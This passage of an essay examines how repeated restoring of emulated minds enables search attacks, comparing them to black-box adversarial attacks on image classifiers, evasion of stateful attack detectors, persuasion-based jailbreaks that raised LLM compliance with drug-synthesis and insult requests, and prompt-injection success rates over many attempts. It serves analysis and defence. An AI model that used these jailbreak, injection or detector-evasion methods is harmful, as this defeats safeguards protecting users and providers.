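An attacker who runs the whole simulated world has more power than a thief with one copy. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza wrote in 2015, in a passage Chomanski also quotes, that someone who manages such a world would have "godlike powers" over the minds in it. This manager might adjust their psychology directly, cause disasters, resurrect the dead, or change the past by returning to a save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the manager would also have the obligations of a god.

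Schwitzgebel and Garza mention the save point, a term from video games, as one of several powers that support a claim about the manager's duties. In this passage they include the idea of a reset but don't describe anyone using it to search for a request that works.

Their version of the reset removes a weakness in the attacks described so far. Suppose the accountant lives in a simulated town with her sister, who is also an emulation, and on Wednesday evening the host restores only the accountant to her state that morning. The sister remembers a lunch that the accountant doesn't, and the two of them may work out what happened. If the host restores the whole town, neither of them remembers the lunch, but each attempt then means running everyone again. In a town of 1,000 people, 5,000 one-minute attempts would cost about $83,000 instead of $83, unless he could pause the people who didn't matter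 to the attempt.

Other writers worry about rulers who reset whole communities. Whoever sets up a virtual city could program it to return to an earlier state whenever the wrong person came to power or a new religion spread. The city would keep resetting until the citizens happened to produce a history that the ruler could accept, and they would never learn that they had once voted him out. This scenario is extreme, since it needs a ruler whom nobody outside the city can stop, but it is a form of repeated attempt that requires no skill at persuasion.

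### Resetting workers and testing them

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes restarts that the emulations agree to. Its superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman explains that such a group could get a clear picture of its members' loyalties by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by examining their software directly.

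New experiences could still change a loyal copy's values. Shulman suggests that copies could consent to be deleted after working for a short time and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state, which would prevent "ideological drift".

This has most of the parts of the attack: a saved state, many copies, staged situations and regular restarts. The group's purpose, though, is to find out what its members will do, and they are willing. But a tester who finds every situation in which a copy stays loyal will also find those in which it doesn't, and anyone who stole the results would have a list of situations to try. The results may also overstate loyalty, since Hanson expects emulations to be especially loyal when they suspect a test.

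Shulman's arrangement would also help attackers who never get hold of a saved state. Suppose a superorganism employs a guard and replaces him with a fresh copy every morning. A visitor tries a forged pass on Monday, and the guard turns him away. On Tuesday he tries a story about a broken pipe. A human guard would recognise him by the end of the week, but this one meets him for the first time every day, so the organisation's own resets let him keep trying. The organisation could, and surely would, give each new guard a list of yesterday's visitors, but the more the guard learns about the past, the more room there is for the drift that the resets were supposed to prevent.

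In Bradley and Saad's example, testing goes much further. Once Emma's company has made her behave well in ordinary circumstances, it puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and changes her when they don't. It also uses trial and error to find a life history that leaves her holding the company's values deeply, in a way that feels authentic to her, which is a more ambitious aim than getting her to agree to a single request.

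In the story, the company spends about 10 million subjective years on this stage, in just under two calendar years. That is about 5 trillion subjective minutes. If all of that time went to one-minute attempts, a method that works once in a billion tries would be expected to succeed about 5,000 times. The numbers are invented, though, and because the company also edits Emma, they can't show how far experience alone would change her.

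The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, imagines what people would know after decades of restarting the same man. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about Miguel Acevedo, whose brain scan is the first that anyone can run. People copy the scan all over the world and put him to work, and each time he wakes at the same moment of his life. His handlers have standard procedures for making uploads cooperate, but they seldom need them with him, because he wakes up cheerful and eager to hear which experiment he is in. They know what he will say and what to tell him because they have started him so many times, not because anyone set out to search for the right approach. The story is not evidence of how a real emulation would react, but it shows how routine such knowledge could become.

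### Agreeing to be copied and restarted

Hanson describes several ways emulations might use the same ability for their own purposes. He calculates that they could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time, which makes about 105,000 copies per subjective year. At 1.3 petabytes each, those copies would fill about 137 exabytes unless the emulations stored only the changes, so he is assuming far cheaper storage than today's.

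He suggests that courts could use archived copies to clarify what someone knew and intended. Suppose the accountant signed a false invoice at 10:15 and later says she thought it was genuine. The court starts the copy she saved at 10:14 and asks what she knows about the invoice. This copy hasn't heard of the trial and has had no time to prepare a story, which makes her a better witness in some ways than any living defendant.

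Her answers have the same weakness as the recording of the share sale, because an investigator could question her many times in private and play the jury only the answer that sounded guilty. A court that wanted to use such evidence would have to decide in advance how many times anyone may run the copy and what they may ask, and enforce those limits on its own investigators. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history, and a record that the investigator couldn't alter would help.

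Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg asking whether all copies of a person would be legally responsible for what that person did before the copying. The witness here was copied before the act, so she hasn't signed anything, but her evidence may convict the version of her who signed a minute later.

Hanson describes what he calls a "safe". An emulation often knows something that would change someone else's mind but that she can't reveal. Hanson thinks a safe could let her show the other person that they would agree with her if they knew it too.

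Suppose the accountant's colleague wants to lend money to one of her clients. She knows that the client is close to bankruptcy, but she can't say so. Each of them makes a copy of themselves, and the two copies go into a sealed computer. Her copy tells his copy everything, and his copy sends out one bit, meaning yes or no to the loan. Both copies then end. The colleague learns that he would refuse the loan if he knew what she knows, and he learns nothing else about the client.

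Hanson thinks emulations would readily make this kind of bargain. Short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would do most of their work, and emulations would think of a spur's end as a part of their life they chose not to remember. The colleague's spur is unlikely to object to an arrangement he agreed to an hour earlier.

The safe's security depends heavily on how many times people use it. Suppose the colleague is dishonest and wants to know exactly how much the client owes, a whole number of dollars below 1,048,576. Written in binary, that number has at most 20 digits. His copy could ignore the question about the loan and send out the first digit. In the next session, a new copy could send the second. After 20 sessions he would have the whole number, even though each session returned only the one bit allowed.

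The accountant can cheat as well. In the safe, the other man's copy is alone with hers, which can tell him anything, and he can't check it with anyone or warn his original afterwards. If she controls the computer, she can also rerun the session until she gets the answer she wants. Suppose she has invented the bankruptcy, and his copy would believe her only 1 time in 20. After 100 secret sessions, she would have a 99.4% chance of having convinced him at least once. He would then trust that answer because it seems to be his own. The arrangement works only if both of them can be sure that the two copies met exactly once.

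### Whether competing hosts would protect an emulation

The philosopher Chomanski asks whether it is permissible to create someone who will always be at another person's mercy. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this vulnerability as a matter of degree. The more independent people there are who could supply what she needs, the less vulnerable she is to any one of them.

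Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo given a human life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality and moods, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone always did what justice requires, but accepting would clearly be wrong if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Real people fall somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on what we can expect others to do with such power, and therefore largely on institutions.

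He doubts that a central authority would do the job, because imperfect people would run it too. Interest groups could capture a licensing system. On inspections and punishment, he cites several studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He is no more hopeful about the review boards that oversee research on human subjects, since there is little solid evidence that they work.

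Chomanski proposes competition instead. Emulations could earn money and use some of it to hire agencies to protect them. The agencies would compete for customers, and an emulation whose agency failed her could switch to another. She might also be free to choose her citizenship, so that governments would compete for her taxes. Chomanski calls these solutions schematic. They would probably work well enough against a host who neglects his customers or charges too much, because a customer who notices this can leave.

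They work much less well against a host who restores her. The accountant has to know that something is wrong in order to leave, and he has erased every run in which she found out. She also has to reach the rival agency, but she runs on his computer and he controls her calls. He can pose as the agency, tell her that her current arrangements are good, and restore her if she doesn't believe him.

Moving may not help either, because the old host can keep a saved state after she leaves. The definition that Chomanski starts from is about withholding things, which he notes is different from mere susceptibility to harm. Having more hosts to choose from protects her against withholding, but her risk of harm from a saved state grows with the number of people who have ever held one. Suppose each host has a 2% chance of keeping a copy and abusing it. After she has lived with ten hosts, there is an 18%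 chance that at least one has done so, about nine times the risk from living with only one.

Chomanski considers secrecy in a footnote. He replies that it would be a problem for any other system too, that creating emulations would take a lot of money and staff, and that agencies would have a motive to look for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. These are reasonable points about creating emulations, but running a stolen one takes only one person and one computer. The price search needs three and a half hours of computing at normal speed, which energy monitoring could not distinguish from ordinary use.

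Two of his other suggestions hold up better than the freedom to leave. One, in another footnote, is that people could contract with protection agencies before they are scanned, if the emulation would be the same person as the original. The living accountant remembers every conversation she has with a prospective host, and he can't restore her to last week if she turns him down. She will lose these advantages once she is scanned, so she would be wise to negotiate beforehand and to insist that someone other than the host can inspect his computers without notice.

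The other suggestion comes from his discussion of emulated animals. Since a cat can't complain or sign a contract, Chomanski would let other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. The accountant can sign contracts, but she can't complain about a run she has forgotten. An outsider who stood to profit from exposing the host would have a reason to look for the evidence she lacks. Chomanski admits that such plaintiffs would gain from abuse, and suggests liability insurers might keep them in check. The greater problem here is that a careful host would leave little evidence.

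Chomanski makes a similar complaint about Sandberg's own remedies, which are strict privacy, legal ownership of the hardware on which an emulation runs, encryption, and tamper-resistant hardware. He argues that somebody has to enforce these remedies, and we have just agreed that we can't trust people with such power. That seems right about the law, but only partly right about encryption. People have to build the system honestly, but afterwards it would keep the accountant's thoughts private even from a host determined to read them. It wouldn't stop the host from restarting her, which Christiano's defence is meant to prevent.

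## Black-box search against image classifiers

An attacker who can only send messages to an encrypted emulation and read the replies has to search without seeing inside it. Computer scientists call this black-box search and have studied it most thoroughly on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "tiger cat". The usual goal is to find an adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that people barely notice, but which the classifier labels incorrectly.

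Each picture the attacker sends is a query. A system that answers any number of queries, always from the same state, is called an oracle, and a classifier is one. A host turns an emulation into something similar by restoring it after every attempt. A classifier is far simpler than a mind, so these results are evidence about emulations only by analogy, but researchers have at least counted how many attempts a search takes.

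### Working backwards from a wrong answer

When a classifier returns only its best label, an attacker can change a picture of a cat in a thousand ways, get "tiger cat" every time, and not learn which change came closest to working. As *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out, the label typically changes only at or near the boundary between two labels, so the search has to stay in that narrow region.

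*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants and gradually makes it look like the photograph to be misclassified. To get a photograph of a tiger cat labelled "Dalmatian", for example, the attack starts from a photograph of a real Dalmatian. At each step, the program makes a small random change that leaves the picture as far from the cat photograph as before, then moves it slightly towards the cat. If the classifier still returns "Dalmatian", the program keeps the new picture. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one and tries another random change. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat but the classifier still returned "Dalmatian". An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier returns can start from random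 noise.

The program also adjusts the size of its steps. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the random sideways moves should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the shape of the boundary, so the program shortens them.

On ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries to make its change to an image as small as it could, though the change was almost invisible after far fewer. The final changes were about as small as those found by methods with full access to the classifier's workings. The attack also fooled two commercial classifiers that recognise brands and celebrities, although some of those pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

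An attacker who hosts the emulated accountant could work backwards too. Suppose she once sent a client his tax file after a call in which twelve things suggested that he was who he claimed to be, among them his face, his phone number and a remark about their last meeting. The attacker has a recording of the call and a saved state from just before it. He restores her and stages the call again without the video, and she still sends the file. He leaves out the remark as well, she refuses, and he puts it back. After twelve runs, one for each item, he knows which items she relies on, and an impostor has to forge only those. He needs more runs if extra evidence can make her more suspicious. The buyer who found her minimum price used the same idea but varied only one number.

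### What a score is worth

Many classifiers also return a confidence score with each label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when the classifier returns less information. For each picture, they picked a wrong label at random and tried to make the classifier return it, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. With the scores for every label, their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score it needed 49,624, and with the label alone it needed 2.7 million, about 234 times as many as with all the scores.

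Scores help because they show which way to go. The program makes a random pattern of pixel changes, adds it to one copy of the picture, subtracts it from another, and compares the scores for the wanted label. Over n such patterns it computes

direction = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] × u,

where x is the picture, u is a random pattern, σ is its strength, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to the wanted label. Patterns that raise the score count in favour, those that lower it count against, and the sum estimates the direction in which the score rises fastest. The program takes a small step that way and repeats the process.

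When a classifier returned no scores, Ilyas and colleagues submitted many copies of the same picture, each with small random changes. Their score was the fraction of copies for which the classifier's top label was the one they wanted.

A host could do the same with the accountant by putting one argument to her in 100 runs with fresh noise and counting how often she agrees. This works when the argument already succeeds fairly often, but it is slow when the argument rarely succeeds. He would need about 12,000 runs per argument to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, one that works once in 1,000 tries from one that works twice in 1,000.

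The attacker would much rather have a signal he can read from a single run, and a person gives off many. She pauses, asks a follow-up question, or says no in a way that invites another try. If the query counts for classifiers carried over unchanged to one-minute conversations at $1 an hour, a search using all the scores would take eight days and cost $192, and a search using only yes or no answers would take more than five years and cost $45,000. There is no reason to expect the same counts, but the gap shows how much an attacker might gain from watching her reactions.

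Hesitation is a less reliable signal than a classifier's score. The score decides the label, so raising the wrong label's score always brings the attacker closer to getting that label. The accountant may pause because she is tempted, suspicious, or trying to remember a date. An attacker who takes every pause as progress may be moving towards an argument that puts her on her guard.

### How many queries it takes now

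The early query counts are out of date. The attack in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) needed a median of 36 queries, and an average of 131, to make a ResNet-50 return any wrong label, using only the labels it returned. It succeeded on 97.5% of 200 pictures within 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries are not directly comparable, because that search ran until the change could get no smaller, while Liu and colleagues stopped once every pixel was within 5% of its original value.

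Getting a classifier to give one particular wrong label is still much harder than getting it to give any wrong label. Starting from one example picture of the target class, *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 40.2% of pictures within 5,000 queries, even though each pixel could change by up to 20% of its range. With 30 examples, it succeeded on 77.4%.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Wanted label | Largest change per pixel | Median queries | Success |
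|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Every score | One in particular | 5% | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label and its score | One in particular | 5% | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Label only | One in particular | 5% | 2.7 million | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | Any wrong one | 5% | 36 | 97.5% within 1,000 queries |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | One in particular | 20% | 645 | 40.2% within 5,000 queries |

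Attacks that aim for one particular label are the better comparison for an emulation, because someone who wants a password needs that specific reply, not just any unusual one.

Much of the improvement comes from a better starting point. Liu and colleagues choose the first change from the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, before sending any queries, and then alter whole runs of neighbouring pixels together. With the main setting tuned in advance, their method fooled the classifier within five queries on 20.5% of pictures. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead save queries by using other classifiers as a guide to the one under attack. Both methods use general knowledge about the target in place of queries. An attacker who already knows what tends to persuade accountants would likewise start well ahead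 of one who tries arguments at random.

Yuan and colleagues also found that varied starting points matter. An older method, RayS, generates first attempts that are almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.994, where 1 means the same direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, it found a usable starting point in 41.6% of trials, using an average of about 5,800 queries per trial. GuidedRay used ten example pictures and varied them by rotating, cropping and recolouring. It found a starting point in 98.5% of trials, with an average of 334 queries. Part of that gain comes from the examples, which RayS doesn't use, but RayS's attempts also failed together because they were so similar.

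An attack's success also depends on how the classifier was trained. Yuan and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. Within 5,000 queries they succeeded on 5.7% of pictures, compared with 81.0% for a classifier of the same design without that training. The resistant classifiers also keep no memory of the attack, but their fixed responses are harder to change by altering the picture. This gives some hope that a mind facing every attempt without memory could also resist. These results come from one attack with a limited number of queries, though, and a better attack might succeed much more often.

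### Putting a memory in front of the classifier

All of these searches work by comparing the classifier's outputs, and a comparison is useful only if nothing but the picture changed between the two queries. A classifier stays the same even after a million queries, so the attacker can combine all of its outputs to find its weak points.

Earlier defences judged each picture on its own. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) left the classifier unchanged and added a system that compares each new picture with the user's earlier ones. A second network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, which are similar for pictures that look alike, and the system stores these under the user's account. If a new picture's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the store is too small, the system flags an attack, and the provider can close the account.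 Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

They then ran the Boundary Attack and the label-only method of Ilyas and colleagues against the protected classifier. Both still succeeded every time, but the Boundary Attack set off 288 flags on average and the other method 6,377. Each set off one flag for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures to compare before it can flag anything, so it was catching the attacks almost as fast as it could. If the attacker loses an account with each flag, he loses hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one mislabelled picture.

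Attackers can sometimes open many accounts cheaply, so later detectors keep one memory for all users. Blacklight, one of the best known, refuses any query too similar to an earlier one from any user. Its memory is finite, and its designers assumed that the provider would empty it once a day. They estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

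*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda et al., 2023) presents a quicker way to get past detectors that refuse similar queries. The method first uses refusals to learn how different two queries must be, then chooses changes just large enough to get through, replacing any that the detector still rejects. It raised the success rate of the best attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% against four detectors, including Blacklight.

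A defender can make the detector stricter, but then it flags more innocent users, whose queries can also resemble each other, as frames from a security camera do. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how well a broad class of these detectors can perform. *AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes another detector, describes the trade-off in existing ones as poor.

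Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, detect attacks by how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each picture based on the last answer, so the scores for his pictures follow a pattern that the scores for ordinary camera footage shouldn't. In its best results, their detector caught every attack sequence and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless ones, against 42% for an earlier detector. They also report that it withstands the method of Feng and colleagues. These results should be treated with some caution, because Blacklight's designers had also reported that no attack got through. Even a 6% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If 1 sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the provider gets about 60 false alarms for every real one.

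Attacks have come to need fewer queries. The median attack by Liu and colleagues takes 36, fewer than the 50 that Chen and colleagues' detector needs before it can flag anything. Liu and colleagues also report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

An emulation could benefit from a memory of this kind, as the superorganism's guard would from a list of yesterday's visitors. If a company lets customers talk to fresh copies of the accountant, it can log every conversation and notice that somebody has asked for the same client's file in forty different ways. The log should cover all customers together, since an attacker can use a new name each time. The company should also be careful about how it refuses him, because if it ends the call whenever he mentions the file, he soon learns to approach the subject more slowly.

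None of this helps when the attacker is the host, who keeps the log himself, or when the attacker has a stolen copy. Chen and colleagues' detector has the same limitation, since it can't detect an attacker who builds a substitute classifier on his own computer and searches against that.

### Where a person differs from a classifier

A program can turn one photograph into another through a series of blends, in steps as small as it likes, as the Boundary Attack does on its way from the Dalmatian to the cat. No such series connects "please send me the file" with "your sister is in hospital", and changing one word can make a harmless message alarming. An attacker who has nearly succeeded with one message may therefore learn little about which message to try next. The methods should carry over better to things in a conversation that do vary smoothly, such as a price, the length of a silence, or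 the pitch and speed of a voice. For the words themselves, language models are a closer comparison than image classifiers.

A classifier also has to return a label from a fixed list for every picture, even random noise, but the accountant can ask who is calling, change the subject or hang up. To run a search, the attacker has to come up with his own way of ranking these replies.

In another way, the accountant is easier to attack than a classifier. Attacks on classifiers have to work within a tight limit on how much the picture may change. Without that limit, an attacker who wanted the label "Dalmatian" could submit a photograph of a Dalmatian. An attacker can say anything to the accountant, unless he has to show the recording to a lawyer afterwards.

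The host may not need a black-box search. He runs the emulation, so unless something like Christiano's encrypted home prevents it, he can record the activity of every neuron while she thinks about his offer. With this kind of access, attacks on image classifiers can need far fewer runs. Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with DeepFool, which works backwards through the classifier's calculations to find out how each pixel affects the result. DeepFool needed about 7 ordinary runs of the classifier and 37 backward ones, while the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million ordinary runs.

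This would be hard to repeat on a brain. DeepFool works because the classifier has a known output for each label, so the attacker knows which number to increase. Nobody can identify the neurons that stand for "I will sell at $250,000". Neurons that fire only when their input crosses a threshold are another obstacle, because one small change to the input often has no effect and another suddenly has a large one. Designers of classifiers have added similar abrupt steps to block methods like DeepFool. Label-only searches can get past this defence because they don't need to work backwards from the output.

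A host who can't read the recordings might still be able to use them. He could record 1,000 runs, note which ended in agreement, and train a program to predict the outcome from her brain activity in the first ten seconds. He could then use its predictions to score later attempts. But the program needs many examples of both outcomes, and if she agrees only once in 1,000 runs, it has one example of agreement. He could instead train it to predict something she does more often, such as staying on the line after the first minute, and hope that the same signs precede agreement on something that matters to her.

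## Language models that begin every conversation afresh

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is the nearest thing to a conversational mind that people can already reset. It consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to choose each next word of a reply. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary conversation doesn't change them. Every new chat therefore starts from the same parameters, and nothing carries over from earlier chats unless the provider stores notes about the user.

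Within a chat, the model's memory is the text so far, so a transcript can serve as a saved state. Someone who keeps the first five exchanges can return to that point as often as they like, and the file takes up a few kilobytes, compared with a petabyte or more for a saved emulation. The computer usually picks words partly at random, so the same question can get a different reply each time, much as an emulation's response could vary with noise.

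A language model learned from text by a vast number of people and does not emulate anyone's brain. Developers also train it to help strangers, while the emulated accountant has her own interests, secrets and a lifetime of memories. A model's responses to repeated attempts are therefore evidence about her only by analogy, but they are the best available evidence on attempts made in words.

### Human persuasion techniques

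Psychologists have found that people agree to requests more often when, for example, an expert backs the request or they have already agreed to a smaller one. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven such principles of persuasion also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it to call the user a jerk and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and expected it to resist both requests.

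For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. In the authority test, the user said that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, had promised that the model would help. In the control, the promise came from Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. They ran 1,000 separate conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt type, or 28,000 in all. A language model judged whether each reply complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

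Compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
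| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Commitment had the largest effect. In the insult test, the user first asked the model to call them a bozo. After doing so, it also called them a jerk in all 1,000 conversations. An attacker with an emulation would save its state just after the person had agreed to something small. Meincke and colleagues did something similar in the scarcity test, where the user first said that only 60 seconds were left to help. They generated the model's answer once and reused it in every later conversation, so that each one continued from the same point.

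The control prompts were not meant to persuade, yet the rate at which they got the model to call the user a jerk ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%, depending on the wording around the request. The highest rate came from a control that mentioned a study in which 8% of language models had agreed to such requests. Small differences in wording affected the model's compliance more than most of the persuasion principles did. That makes it hard to say how much any one principle contributed, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking them. An attacker, though, doesn't need to know why a wording works and has good reason to try many.

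The experiment also shows the independent-tries formula in its simplest form. Within each group of 1,000 conversations, the prompt was the same and only the random choice of words varied. The control for the unity test got an insult 2.1% of the time, which is a direct measurement of p, the chance of success on one try. Sending that prompt in 100 separate conversations would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one insult, whereas a person asked the same thing 100 times would refuse more firmly or leave.

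The 72% may not apply more widely. Meincke and colleagues tested one small model, in English. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion made a difference only about half the time. In the other cases, the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused regardless. The researchers also note that the effects were about ten times as large as those typical of experiments on people. People might therefore be much harder to persuade by the same means.

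It isn't clear that commitment works on a language model for the same reason it works on people. A model continues a text in a likely way, and another insult is likely after a transcript in which the model has just insulted the user. This can explain the second insult without assuming that the model wants to be consistent.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the work more carefully in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They ran 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances with three newer models that reason in writing before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each of the seven principles raised compliance in all three models, though 2 of these 21 effects were not statistically significant. Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from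 47% to 83%, while liking raised it only from 19% to 26%.

The 35.3% is not a typical rate of compliance with dangerous requests, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained in a pilot test. Persuasion can't show an effect where the answer never varies. Some of the prompts are also far from ordinary persuasion. The scarcity prompt addressed an imaginary chemistry program that was about to restart, and one of the authority prompts had Marie Curie ask the question.

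The models sometimes noticed attempts to persuade them. One wrote in its chain of reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues compare this to people becoming harder to persuade once they recognise a tactic. A person remembers the tactic in the next conversation, but the model does not. Anyone who can read the model's reasoning also learns which compliment was too obvious.

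### After 10, 100 or 200 attempts

The best figures on repeated attempts come from tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model will read while it works for somebody else. An accountant who found a forged note in a client's folder telling her to send the accounts to a new address would probably ask who had written it. A model can more easily confuse such a note with the user's instructions, because it receives the instructions and the contents of the folder as a single stretch of text.

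Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, publishes the success rates of prompt injection attacks by number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

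VentureBeat reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose only to 78.6% over 200 attempts.

Anthropic's newest figures come from a different test, which covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, says it replaced the older test because Claude models had almost reached the best possible results on that one. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

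| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula, if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

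The measured rate is below the formula's value in every row, and the gap is largest where there were the most attempts. Against Opus 4.5, 100 real attempts did about as well as 21 independent ones would have, and against Opus 4.6, 200 real attempts did about as well as 8 independent ones.

One likely cause is that the attempts resemble each other, so they fail together. The other is that the test averages over cases that differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt on Opus 4.5 has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of cases, and no attempt works in the remaining 37%. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after 10 and 63.0% after 100, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

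Three numbers can't prove that this is what happened, and they provide very little information about the hard cases. Suppose instead that attempts in those 37% of cases succeed once in 10,000 tries. The success rate after 100 attempts would differ by less than half a percentage point, but after 10,000 attempts it would be 86% instead of 63%. A curve that flattens at 100 attempts may have reached its limit, or it may still be rising too slowly for a test of that length to detect.

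If emulated people differed in the same way, the flattening would protect some of them but would do little to stop an attacker who could choose his victims. He could make ten attempts on each of 1,000 stolen emulations, keep the ones that gave in and ignore the rest. An attacker who needs one particular accountant's signature might find her hard to sway, but he may have many saved states of her and could try each as a new case.

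The figures for Opus 4.6 support the idea that the situation can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios in a web browser.

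A long run of failed attacks is evidence only about the kinds of attack that people tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes this point about a test in which some 6,000 attempts against one AI assistant all failed, since a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would make a success rate above about 1 in 2,000 unlikely, but only for attackers like those who took part. Developers therefore also test with adaptive attackers, which use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Anthropic gives its own adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

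Most of these numbers come from the company that sells the model. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no such figures. A single score can be badly misleading when an attacker can try again, as the two rows for Opus 4.5 show.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, provides independent figures from a contest held that November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The most resistant model broke its rules on 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant on 11.4%. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Some of the others may have made just a few attempts, but success still seems to depend heavily on who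 is trying. The 2.8% average is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of someone who never succeeds or someone who finds a method that works and keeps reusing it.

### A served model and a copy of one's own

In most of these tests, the model runs on the developer's computers, and people can only send it messages. The developer sees every conversation, so it can notice if, say, 300 accounts ask for the same thing in slightly different words. It can also limit how often anyone may ask, and close accounts. Detectors that keep track of earlier pictures sent to an image classifier use the same idea, but two requests with the same aim can share hardly any words, which makes them harder to match than two nearly identical photographs.

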